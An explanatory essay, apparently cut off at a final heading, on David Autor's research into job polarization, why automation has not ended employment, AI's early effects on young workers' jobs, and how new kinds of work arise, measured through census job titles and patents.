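# David Autor on job polarization, new work and why automation has not ended employment

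## Job polarization: how computers reduced the share of middle-wage jobs

David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studies how machines change people's work. Much of his research concerns the decades after 1980, when computers spread through offices and factories. During that time, the share of workers in middle-wage jobs fell, while the shares in low-wage and high-wage jobs rose. Economists call this job polarization, and Autor and his co-authors attribute much of it to what computers can and cannot do.

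### Three kinds of task

By the late 1990s economists had solid evidence that firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates, but they had less to say about why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain the correlation by breaking jobs down into tasks and asking what computers do at work. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. A skill is a capability that a worker brings to tasks. Most jobs combine several tasks, and a machine may take over only some of them.

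A routine task is one that a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules. Calculating a payroll and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line are both routine, because the same steps work every time. Cleaning hotel rooms may be just as boring, but it is not routine, because guests leave every room in a different state and nobody has written rules that cover all of them.

A conventional program needs explicit rules. The programmer must work out every step in advance, including what the machine should do in each contingency, and the machine then repeats the steps quickly and without variation. Autor, Levy and Murnane compare the computer with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of the inventor. People do some tasks well without being able to state the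 rules they follow, which Autor calls Polanyi's paradox, and programmers cannot write instructions for these tasks. The 2003 paper's examples were driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a personal check.

Nonroutine work divides into abstract and manual tasks. Abstract tasks need problem-solving, intuition, creativity or persuasion, as when a doctor works out a diagnosis or a manager wins over a client. Manual tasks need physical adaptability, recognition of one's surroundings or personal contact, as when a home health aide helps a patient out of bed. Autor uses this three-way scheme of routine, abstract and manual tasks in his later writing. The 2003 paper classified tasks as routine or nonroutine and as cognitive or manual. It labeled repetitive assembly work "routine manual", while the later scheme counts it simply as routine.

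The paper also puts the argument into a production function:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labor, L_N is nonroutine labor and C is computer capital. Because L_R and C are added together, computers are perfect substitutes for people in routine tasks, and an employer will pay no more for a unit of routine labor than for the computer capital that does the same work. When the price of that capital falls, the routine wage falls with it and employers buy more computers. The value of one more unit of nonroutine labor is β × [(L_R + C) / L_N]^(1−β), which rises as C rises. For example, if β is one half and cheaper computing quadruples the total routine input while L_N stays the same, an extra unit of nonroutine labor becomes worth twice as much. Workers in the model differ in how good they are at each kind of task, and as the pay gap widens,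 more of them switch from routine to nonroutine work.

To test this, the three economists matched the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government catalogue of what each occupation requires, with census and survey records from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, the economy used less labor in routine tasks and more in nonroutine analytic and interactive ones. The shift was largest in the industries that computerized fastest. It was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers were common, and accelerated in each later decade. It also appeared among workers at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce cannot be the main reason for it. The economists estimate that their model explains 60 percent of the shift in relative demand towards college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998, with almost half of that effect coming from changes in tasks within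 the same occupations.

### From tasks to the wage ranking

By itself, the 2003 model predicts a shift toward higher-paid jobs. It largely omits manual tasks, on the assumption that computers neither replace them nor help much with them. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) explains polarization by considering where each kind of task falls in the wage ranking. Bookkeepers, clerks and machine operators did mostly routine tasks and earned middling wages. Professionals, technicians and managers do most of the abstract tasks and are near the top. Cleaners, cooks, guards and care aides do manual tasks and are near the bottom, because a great many people can do that work. A technology that replaces routine tasks therefore reduces the share of middle-wage jobs and raises the shares of high-wage and low-wage jobs.

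The incentive to make that replacement was enormous. Autor cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, and that most of the fall came after 1980.

In the United States, four middle-skill groups of occupations (sales; office and administrative work; production, craft and repair; and operators, fabricators and laborers) accounted for 60 percent of employment in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Service occupations, whose share had barely changed between 1959 and 1979, began to grow quickly, and after 1980 new kinds of jobs also started to appear mainly at the two ends of the ranking. Autor reproduces figures by Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons showing that the middle-wage share also fell in each of 16 European countries between 1993 and 2010, by amounts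 from 4.9 percentage points in Portugal to 14.9 in Ireland. Such a widespread pattern points to a common cause, but the difference between Portugal and Ireland suggests that it was not the only one. Autor names import competition, offshoring, weaker unions and changes in the minimum wage among the others.

National totals cannot separate these causes well, so Autor and David Dorn compared local labor markets in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013). They measured the share of each market's employment that was in routine-heavy occupations before computers spread. If computers drive polarization, the places with the most routine work should change the most. Between 1980 and 2005 those places adopted more information technology, and their less-educated workers moved into service jobs in larger numbers. Earnings there grew at both ends of the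 distribution, and skilled workers moved in. This is better evidence than two national trends that coincide, though places with a lot of clerical and factory work may differ from others in more than their exposure to computers.

The share of middle-wage jobs can shrink without mass layoffs of clerks and machinists. In *The Anatomy of Polarization*, Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues (2026) followed French workers from 1984 to 2021 and found that polarization after 1994 came almost entirely from a collapse in the entry of people without work into routine jobs, especially routine-cognitive office jobs. In France, at least, the adjustment fell more on would-be entrants than on people already in those jobs.

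### Why wages did not follow

As employers sought more professionals and cleaners and fewer clerks, professionals' pay rose relative to clerks' pay. The pay of cleaners and other low-wage workers did too, but only for a while. Autor explains this difference with three forces.

Complementarity means that making one input cheaper or better raises the value of another. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one percent. The elasticity of demand measures how much more of a service people buy when its price falls or their incomes rise. The elasticity of labor supply measures how much more labor people offer in an occupation when its wage rises.

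All three factors favor doctors. Computers complement their work strongly by making test results, records and medical research easier to find, which leaves doctors more time to interpret them. Demand for health care has grown faster than technology has raised what doctors can do. Supply responds slowly because a new professional needs at least five to ten years of college and graduate training. Young American men were also slow to respond to the rising pay of graduates. Among those with under ten years of work experience, the college-educated supplied about 40 percent of hours worked in 1975 and almost the same share in 2005.

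A cleaner's core tasks use hardly any information, so cheap computing adds little to the value of an hour of cleaning. Demand for such services responds weakly to price but rises with income, so computers can increase the number of cleaners by making other people richer, even if the work itself doesn't change. But cleaning takes little training, so when wages start to rise, other people can enter the job, including former clerks and machine operators, which limits the increase. Wages can still rise somewhat because employers must pay enough to keep cleaners from leaving for sectors where productivity and pay are growing.

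The wage record fits this account reasonably well. Pay in manual occupations rose in the 1990s, when the labor market was extremely tight. After 2000, employment in these occupations grew faster and their wages fell. Between 1999 and 2007, real wages dropped in roughly the lowest-paid 15 percent of the occupational ranking. Autor has a "strong hunch" that people who could no longer find middle-wage jobs had crowded into manual work, but the timing alone is not enough to confirm this.

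### The dispute over polarization and inequality

The most extensive criticism came from two left-leaning think tanks, the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for Economic and Policy Research. In *Don't Blame the Robots*, Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) disputed the claim that polarization explains why American wages grew so unequal from the end of the 1970s. They took no position on whether computers had caused polarization.

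Mishel and colleagues base much of their case on timing. In the long series they compiled, high-wage occupations grew from 20.9 percent of employment in 1959 to 34.0 percent in 2007, and middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s. Yet wages rose quickly at all levels until the 1970s and became more unequal only afterwards. Because the shift in occupations stayed roughly the same throughout, it is a poor explanation for the change in wages.

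Mishel and colleagues also doubted that low-wage employment had grown enough to matter. Low-wage occupations' share of employment fell from 21.1 percent in 1979 to 20.0 percent in 2007, and service occupations gained only 2.1 percentage points over the same period. Nearly all the wage growth in service work came in the late 1990s, when its employment share was flat, and service wages fell in the 2000s as that share rose. Across occupations, they found little or no connection between changes in employment share and changes in pay in each decade. A large and growing part of the rise in inequality occurred among people in the same detailed occupation.

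Autor replied in a footnote that the critique was mostly careful, but that its claim that low-wage service jobs began to grow only in the 2000s contradicted all the other work he knew of that used contemporary occupation codes. Statisticians redraw those codes between censuses, so anyone comparing decades has to make adjustments, and Autor thought the critics' adjustments produced odd results. He conceded more on wages, writing that the evidence for employment polarization was unambiguous and that the real question was how far it helps to explain pay inequality.

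His essay contains a better reply to the point about the 1950s than the footnote does. Before 1980, the middle-wage jobs being lost were those of operatives and laborers, while clerical and sales work was still growing. After 1980, clerical and sales work began to shrink. A single line for all middle-wage jobs falls in both periods and hides this change, which is where one would look for the effect of office computers.

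Economists still disagree about the growth of low-wage jobs. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, grouped workers by their real hourly wage instead of by occupation and found that the share earning middle wages had fallen since 1973. When they grouped workers by occupation, they found that the low-wage share rose only from 2002 to 2012. In a summary for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they describe this rise as too late to reflect the arrival of the relevant technology. The middle-wage share therefore fell under every method discussed here, but whether the low-wage share grew before 2000 depends on how researchers match old occupation codes to new ones. The critics have the stronger case on the causes of wage inequality.

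### The slowdown at the top

Autor also raised a problem with his own account. If computers complement abstract tasks, high-skill jobs should have kept gaining share after 2000 as computers got cheaper. Instead, the best-paid fifth of occupations made no relative gain between 1999 and 2007 and only a modest one by 2012. Losses of employment share had stopped at about the 45th percentile of the skill ranking in the 1980s, but in the later period they reached above the 75th. A graph of employment growth against skill had looked like a U, but by the 2000s it looked more like a downward slope.

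One explanation is that computers had begun to replace professionals too. Autor thought this unlikely, because firms would then have been investing heavily in computers, and in early 2014 investment in information equipment and software was only 3.5 percent of GDP, a level last seen in 1995. He suspected lingering effects of the dot-com bust, and also pointed to the financial crisis and to imports from China after 2001. Investment as a share of GDP is a loose test, because computing prices were falling so fast that a constant share bought far more computing each year. Still, later figures tend to support him. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) reports that this kind of investment has since risen back above 4 percent of GDP, and that jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly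 10 percent in 2024.

### The 2015 prediction and what came after

Autor ended the essay by predicting that employment polarization would "not continue indefinitely". He argued that jobs such as radiology technician and electrician combine routine technical tasks with judgment, adaptability and dealing with people, and that an employer who gave the routine tasks to a machine and the rest to a low-paid helper would get worse work. He therefore expected many middle-skill jobs to last for decades, provided that schools and training programs could supply the workers.

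Polarization did stop, at least in the United States. Deming and colleagues sorted occupations into low-, middle- and high-paid groups and found strong polarization from 2000 to 2010, weaker polarization up to 2016, and none since. Between 2016 and 2022, the low- and middle-paid groups each lost about 2 percentage points of employment share, and the high-paid group gained slightly more than 4. Their finding of strong polarization in the 2000s seems hard to reconcile with that of Autor and his critics, who both found that the employment shares of the best-paid occupations were roughly flat in those years, but three broad groups and a fine ranking of occupations can give different results for the same decade.

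That is the outcome Autor forecast, but it came about differently. Middle-wage jobs kept losing share, while service employment at the bottom stalled in the early 2010s, well before the pandemic, probably because low-wage labor was becoming more expensive. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment between 2013 and 2023. Office and administrative work, long central to middle-wage employment, shrank faster after 2012 than in the decade before. The durable middle-skill jobs Autor had in mind may well exist, hidden in these broad totals, but there have been too few of them to stop the overall share of middle-wage jobs from falling.

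Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) found in *The Unexpected Compression* that low-wage workers' pay rose much faster than anyone else's after the worst of the pandemic, which the earlier pattern gave no reason to expect. The gains went mainly to young workers without college degrees who changed employers. By their measure, the increase offset around one-third of the four-decade rise in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of wages. They attribute the increase to competition among employers. When workers leave readily for a better offer, the supply of labor to any single firm becomes more elastic, and the firm has to pay more to keep its staff. The elasticity that holds down cleaners' wages is different, because it concerns how easily people enter the occupation as a whole.

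Low-wage workers have mostly kept their gains. In *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, Dube found that their wages relative to middle and high wages were still well above their old level in November 2025, although real wages at the 10th percentile hardly grew that year.

The newest evidence is less encouraging for middle-wage jobs. *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures* (Roh and Wilmers, 2026) uses a federal survey that samples about 400,000 workplaces a year and records both occupation and employer. US earnings inequality fell enough between 2014 and 2024 to undo around 40 percent of its rise since 1982, and almost all of the decline in the paper's workplace data came from higher pay in low-wage occupations. Food service, sales and building maintenance workers got real raises of roughly 10 to 15 percent between 2014 and 2021. Middle-paid occupations generally got smaller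 raises, and the employment shares of production and administrative support jobs fell sharply. Low-paid occupations were half as likely as middle-paid ones to be in high-paying workplaces in 2015 and three-quarters as likely by 2021, and their added share of jobs in those workplaces came from middle-paid occupations.

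## The 2015 essay: why automation had not ended employment

The share of American workers employed in agriculture fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, mostly because of machinery and other technologies. Yet the share of the population with paid work rose over the century, even as women moved from the home into the labor market. Unemployment rose and fell with the business cycle but showed no long-run increase. In his 2015 essay, Autor asks why most adults still have jobs when employers buy machines to save labor and the machines do save it.

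Americans had worried about automation before. In 1961 *TIME* magazine ran a story on "The Automation Jobless", and in 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission to study the problem. It concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but took the disruption seriously enough to recommend a guaranteed minimum income for families and government jobs for people who could not find other work.

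### From saved labor to new demand

Autor argues that when a machine makes some of the tasks in a job cheaper or faster, the remaining ones become more valuable. A construction worker who can drive an excavator moves far more earth in a day than one with a shovel, and is worth more to an employer. A worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator loses out.

Higher productivity also raises output and income, and people spend the extra income, often on something other than the product that became cheaper. As farming grew more productive, households spent a smaller share of their income on food. Cars put blacksmiths and stable hands out of work, but motorists wanted roadside motels and fast food. Richer households also buy more cleaning, restaurant meals and haircuts. Some of the demand is for kinds of work that did not exist before, which Autor studied later.

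People kept wanting more as they grew richer. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but most people would not accept that trade. They took part of the gain in income as shorter hours, longer vacations and earlier retirement, but they spend much of their free time buying things, so Autor doubts that demand is close to its limit.

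Rising income and unlimited wants explain why people keep buying more goods and services, but not why producing them should take human workers. That part of the argument depends entirely on the tasks that machines leave to people.

### The O-ring model

Autor illustrates the value of those remaining tasks with a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Its name refers to the rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Production takes n steps, and if any step fails, the whole product fails. If failures are independent, the chance of success is

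P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each q is the reliability of one step. Improving a single step therefore raises P by the size of the improvement multiplied by the reliabilities of all the other steps.

Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, with machines doing nine and a person doing the last. If each machine is 80 percent reliable, all nine work only 13.4 percent of the time, so raising the person's reliability from 80 to 90 percent adds about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of success. If each machine is 99 percent reliable, all nine work 91.4 percent of the time, and the same improvement by the person adds about 9.1 points. The person's improvement is therefore almost seven times as valuable with the better machines.

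But if a machine can also do the tenth step with 99 percent reliability, the line succeeds 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.2 percent when a 90 percent reliable person does that step. The employer gains about 8 points by replacing the person, and would gain more if the other nine steps were more reliable, so the same multiplication that raised the worker's value now favors using a machine instead.

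Even when people still do the last step, the model does not determine how many of them will have jobs. An employer may pay each worker more but hire fewer workers. Whether it hires fewer depends on how much more customers buy, as the case of bank tellers shows.

### Bank tellers before and after 2010

American banks introduced automated teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s, and the number of machines rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Handing out cash was a large part of a teller's job, yet teller employment rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Autor, drawing on the economist James Bessen, explains that ATMs made branches cheaper to run because each one needed fewer tellers. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but banks opened more branches, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Tellers also spent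 less time counting money and more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

The case is weaker than it first looks. If staff per branch falls by a third and the number of branches rises by 40 percent, about 93 percent of the original tellers remain, so on these rounded figures the two effects roughly cancel. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so ATMs were not the only reason they did. Because the labor force was growing, tellers' share of total employment fell throughout. Autor warned that the example "should not be taken as paradigmatic", and thought a teller who could count cash but not build relationships with customers would do badly.

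Teller employment then fell sharply. In *Tellers*, an entry in the US government's occupational handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 tellers in 2010 and forecast 1 percent growth by 2020. In the current edition, it counts 339,200 in 2025, a fall of 39 percent, and forecasts a further 13 percent decline by 2035. Much of the decline came before generative AI. In a separate survey series, the bureau estimated that there were 607,960 tellers in May 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*) and 423,570 in May 2020.

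The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and then fell by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central banking system. The Bureau attributes the loss of teller jobs largely to online banking, including apps that let customers deposit a check by phone. Customers still had other reasons to visit a branch after ATMs took over one task, but banking apps remove many of those reasons.

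The number of teller jobs fell even though tellers' pay rose relative to other occupations. By the Bureau's figures, the median teller earned 71 percent of the median for all occupations in 2010 and 84 percent in 2025. One would expect this if the remaining tellers do more valuable work, but low-wage pay rose generally after the pandemic, which may account for much of the change.

### Polanyi's paradox and two ways round it

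Autor expected people to keep some essential tasks because of Polanyi's paradox, named after Michael Polanyi, an economist, philosopher and chemist who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". Autor's examples of such knowledge include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognizing a bird from a brief glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and forming a hypothesis about something puzzling. People invented arithmetic and formal logic as explicit procedures, so programmers could easily transfer them to computers. Sight, movement and common sense evolved without anyone having to write down how they work.

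Engineers had two ways around the problem. One was to control the environment so that an inflexible machine could work in it. Robots install windshields on an assembly line, but people replace broken ones, because each repair is different. In warehouses that used a system from Kiva, which Amazon bought in 2012, robots carried shelves across a level floor to workers, who picked out the goods. Even Google's self-driving car relied on this method. It compared what its sensors detected with detailed maps that people had prepared by hand, and needed its operator to take over if, say, a crossing guard was directing traffic in place of a signal.

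The other way was machine learning, in which a system infers a pattern from examples. A programmer might define a chair as something with legs, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no back, and removing the back from the definition would include many small tables. A learning system can instead analyze thousands of labeled pictures and estimate which features make an object likely to be a chair, without anyone having to state the rule.

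Autor recognized that machine learning could overcome Polanyi's paradox but was unimpressed by its results. IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*, had answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Some researchers suspected that machine learning would handle typical cases but miss the important exceptions, or that no number of pictures would teach a system what a chair is for. But Autor added that the systems were prototypes and that the technology was improving quickly.

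AI has improved far more than the essay's tone suggested. Models now write persuasive paragraphs and propose hypotheses, two of Autor's examples of tacit skill, and they also write software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites figures showing that the best systems solved 4.4 percent of the real programming problems in SWE-Bench in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. Models have advanced a great deal since.

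Autor's teaching has changed accordingly. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture for MIT graduate students, Autor (2026) presents work by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI learns tacit knowledge from examples and so can draft contracts or diagnose problems. He also warns against assuming that people always add something when they work with AI. He writes that this is certainly false in some cases and may be true only for a time in driving, flight and diagnosis.

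So the fact that nobody can write down a task's rules no longer means that people will keep it. That inference was the essay's main reason for expecting problem-solving and creativity to stay with human workers. The complementarity argument still holds, because it requires only that people keep some tasks that are essential to production, whichever those are.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said ten years earlier that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator, but there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading images, radiologists check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign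 the reports. An aging population has also increased demand, so AI may not be the cause of the shortage. As late as 2012, official forecasters expected the number of bank tellers to hold steady until 2020.

### If machines can do every task

The economist Daniel Susskind accepts that automation has created demand for workers in the past. In *A World Without Work* (2020), he argues that growing demand for a task helps workers only while they are better at it than machines. Farm workers could move into factories and offices because tractors could not do those jobs. If AI can learn the new tasks too, a richer society may buy more of everything and still need fewer workers.

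In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Donghyun Suh model how wages would change as AI advances toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task a person can. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also start falling earlier, if automation frees workers faster than the economy accumulates capital for them to use.

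Two equations from Autor's lecture make the difference clear. With only one type of worker, the economy before full automation is

Y = C^(1−α) × L^α,

where Y is output, C is computing power, L is labor and α is the share of tasks that only people can do. An extra unit of labor is worth α × Y / L, so its value grows as fast as output. After full automation the equation becomes

Y = A × (C + κ × L),

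where A is productivity and κ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labor. An extra unit of labor now adds A × κ, however large the economy becomes.

For example, if α is one half and computing power grows a hundredfold while L stays the same, output and wages both rise tenfold in the first economy. In the second, wages do not rise, and if labor initially received half of all income, its share falls to about 1 percent. Autor's 2003 model already treated computers as perfect substitutes for routine labor. Full automation extends this assumption to all labor. Autor comments that there would still be plenty of work, but it would not matter whether people did it.

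Even a few remaining human tasks would greatly change how automation affects output and labor's share of income. Autor's lecture describes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which the least productive tasks hold back the rest. Software is about 2 percent of US output, and in their example even infinitely productive software would raise total output by only about 2 percent. If some essential tasks always need people, labor's share of income eventually approaches 100 percent. Korinek and three co-authors find more explosive growth in a 2025 model where AI speeds up research on software and hardware, but Autor points out that their assumption about how tasks combine rules out such bottlenecks.

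Autor argued in 2015 that under full automation, the economic problem would be distribution instead of scarcity. Most people get their income by selling labor, which they can do because labor is scarce. If machines made it superfluous, society would be immensely rich but would have to decide who owned the wealth, which Autor expected to be a bitter fight. He cited models by Jeffrey Sachs and others in which robots enrich an older generation that owns capital while younger people face weaker demand for their work. In those models, a suitable tax on capital can leave people better off overall.

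This concedes Susskind and Korinek's main point, that complementarity cannot protect workers once machines can do everything. The remaining disagreement is about whether and how soon that will happen. Autor still thinks it unlikely. At a *Wall Street Journal* panel in June 2026, excerpted in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, he rejected the idea of a world where human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value. His view is more a forecast about technology than an economic argument, and his 2015 forecast about machine learning was too cautious.

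### Employment in late 2026

So far AI has not caused a visible fall in total employment. The clearest sign of change is among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use monthly records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software, to compare occupations by how exposed their tasks are to generative AI. In November 2025 they reported a relative decline of 16 percent in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data up to June, put the decline at 19 percent. It reported no comparable gap for experienced workers and no evidence of job displacement across the economy.

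Employers have mainly hired fewer young people, without more workers leaving or base pay changing. The job losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace human tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they use it mostly to assist workers. This pattern is close to what one would expect from Autor's distinction between substitution and complementarity.

It is harder to say how much of the gap AI caused. Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, but the gap remains when the researchers account for them, and also when they exclude technology firms. However, the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

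Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the effect in a national household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added almost 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. This result and the payroll result can both be true, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes a different one is missing from the payroll count for programmers but is not unemployed.

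European evidence looks similar. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, reports falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations and stable employment overall. Routine office jobs in France had also shrunk mainly because fewer people entered them, so stable total employment could hide a large change for the next generation of workers.

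Autor is more concerned about people who already have careers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, reports that Autor thinks AI may eliminate some specialties while creating others, and that people who lose the old careers will generally be unable to take up the new ones. Autor sees this as the danger, rather than a large net loss of jobs.

This resembles what Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in studying the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that damaged American manufacturing areas. Wages and labor-force participation in the most exposed places stayed low for at least a decade. Some economists, including Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, think AI could have similar effects. Autor disagrees, because Chinese competition hurt the American firms exposed to it, whereas AI can make firms more productive. That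 is a good reason to expect stronger demand for labor overall, but someone whose specialty disappears may not benefit, since a productive employer can hire someone else. The payroll data do not yet show such losses among experienced workers, and the people missing out are mostly those who have not had the chance to acquire a specialty.

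## The study of new work: where new kinds of jobs come from

As farms, textile mills and mines shed workers, people moved into software, health care, finance and entertainment, and many of their jobs had no earlier counterpart. Yet most economists who studied automation, including Autor in the 2003 model, treated the set of human tasks as fixed. Under that assumption, people have less and less left to do as machines take over tasks. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much new work there is in the United States and what causes it to appear. They define new work as job tasks or specialties that need specialized human expertise and that did not exist, or were too rare for anyone to list, in earlier decades.

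The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had already added new tasks to the theory of automation. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, describes two opposing effects. Automation displaces people from tasks they used to do, while new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines "reinstate" them. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that American employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, reinstatement had weakened and productivity had risen less. But they had to infer the new tasks from changes in each industry's mix of occupations and in the share of its income that went to workers.

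Jeffrey Lin of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia developed the method of looking for new work in job titles. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2011), Lin studied why new kinds of jobs appear in some cities more than in others, and identified the jobs by comparing successive government lists of occupational titles. On the 2000 list, 29 of the 30 titles for network and data communication analysts were new, including web designer and chat room host. In the 2009 version of the paper, Lin estimated that 8.2 percent of workers in 1990 had jobs missing from the 1977 list, and that 4.4 percent in 2000 had jobs missing from the 1990 list. These figures do not establish a decline because the lists came from different sources.

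### Eight decades of job titles

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. To sort the answers, Census Bureau staff use an index of about 35,000 occupational titles, grouped into a few hundred occupations. When staff repeatedly see a job that doesn't fit any title, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The index gained "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Many additions have little to do with technology, such as "tattooer" in 1950 and "drama therapist" in 2018.

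A job title may appear in the census index of occupations long after someone first does the job. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as airplane inventor in the next one, four decades before airplane designers had their own entry in the index. Sommeliers were added only in 2010, because until then there were too few to separate from other restaurant servers.

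Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index with the one before and discarded titles that the bureau had merely reworded. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because "software developer" was already listed. As a check, they looked up the titles in Google's database of digitized books. The typical new title entered the index in the decade when books used it most, or in the decade before.

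The public census files give each worker's occupation but not the exact title, so the researchers had to estimate how many people do new work. Following Lin, they assumed that every title within an occupation has the same number of workers. If an occupation has a million workers and 30 of its 100 titles are new, the estimate is that 300,000 of those workers do new work.

On this basis, about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production. These figures do not measure how many jobs innovation has added. For example, a "solar photovoltaic electrician", a title from 2018, has a new specialty within an old trade and might otherwise have been an ordinary electrician.

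The Census Bureau does not systematically remove old titles from its index, since a job that seems extinct may turn up again. The index therefore cannot be used to measure how much work has disappeared. Unused titles also make the 60 percent estimate less certain. It could be too high or too low, because a title from 1950 that nobody holds today still counts as new, while an unused title from 1930 still counts as old.

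Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including many middle-paid production and clerical jobs. After 1980 it shifted to the professions and, to a lesser extent, to low-paid services. Among college-educated workers, new professional work made up for the whole decline in new middle-skill work. Among people with no more than a high school education, new work in low-paid personal and health services made up for most of the decline. Job polarization therefore came from a drop in new middle-paid specialties as well as the loss of existing routine work.

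### Matching patents to occupations

To find out where new titles come from, the researchers analyzed the text of every US utility patent (the ordinary patent for inventions) issued between 1920 and 2018. They distinguished augmentation innovations, which improve or extend what an occupation produces and so can create demand for new expertise, from automation innovations, which substitute for the labor the occupation uses.

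They measured augmentation by comparing each patent with the titles in the census index, which they took as a description of what each occupation produces. They measured automation by comparing each patent with the task descriptions in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the catalogue Autor had used in 2003. Their software represents words as points in space, with related words close together, so it can match texts that use different vocabulary. They kept the closest 15 percent of matches in each decade and gave more weight to patents that other patents cited often.

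A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails counts as augmentation for the occupation that includes nail technicians, and a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine as automation for mail handlers. The same patent can also do both. For example, a patent for storing confidential information augments the work of computer scientists and automates that of billing clerks.

The measures of automation and augmentation overlap heavily. Across occupations, the correlation between them was 0.63 from 1940 to 1980 and 0.74 from 1980 to 2018. Many technologies both automate and augment work, but the text matching may also fail to separate the two cleanly. The results depend on occupations where the measures diverge. After 1980, machinists and radiologic technicians had a lot of automation relative to augmentation, and industrial engineers had the reverse.

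The basic equation is

ln E(N) = β₁ × A + β₂ × M + controls,

where E(N) is the expected number of new titles in an occupation over a decade, and A and M are the logarithms of its augmentation and automation patent counts. The controls include the size of the occupation and the decade. Because the equation is in logarithms, β₁ and β₂ are elasticities.

When the equation includes only augmentation, 10 percent more exposure predicts about 1.8 percent more new titles in a decade. When it includes only automation, the figure is 1.3 percent. When it includes both, the augmentation figure barely changes, at 1.7 percent, but the automation figure drops to 0.2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Automation had seemed to bring new titles because the same occupations tended to be exposed to both kinds of patent. Occupations differ in exposure by far more than 10 percent, so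 these effects are larger than they look. One standard deviation in the augmentation measure is roughly a thirtyfold difference in patents.

This method risks circularity because the census index supplies both the new titles and the text used to measure augmentation. An occupation that has just gained the title "wind turbine technician" will match patents for wind turbines. The researchers got similar results when they removed each decade's new titles before matching the patents, which largely resolves the problem.

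### Breakthroughs and changes in demand

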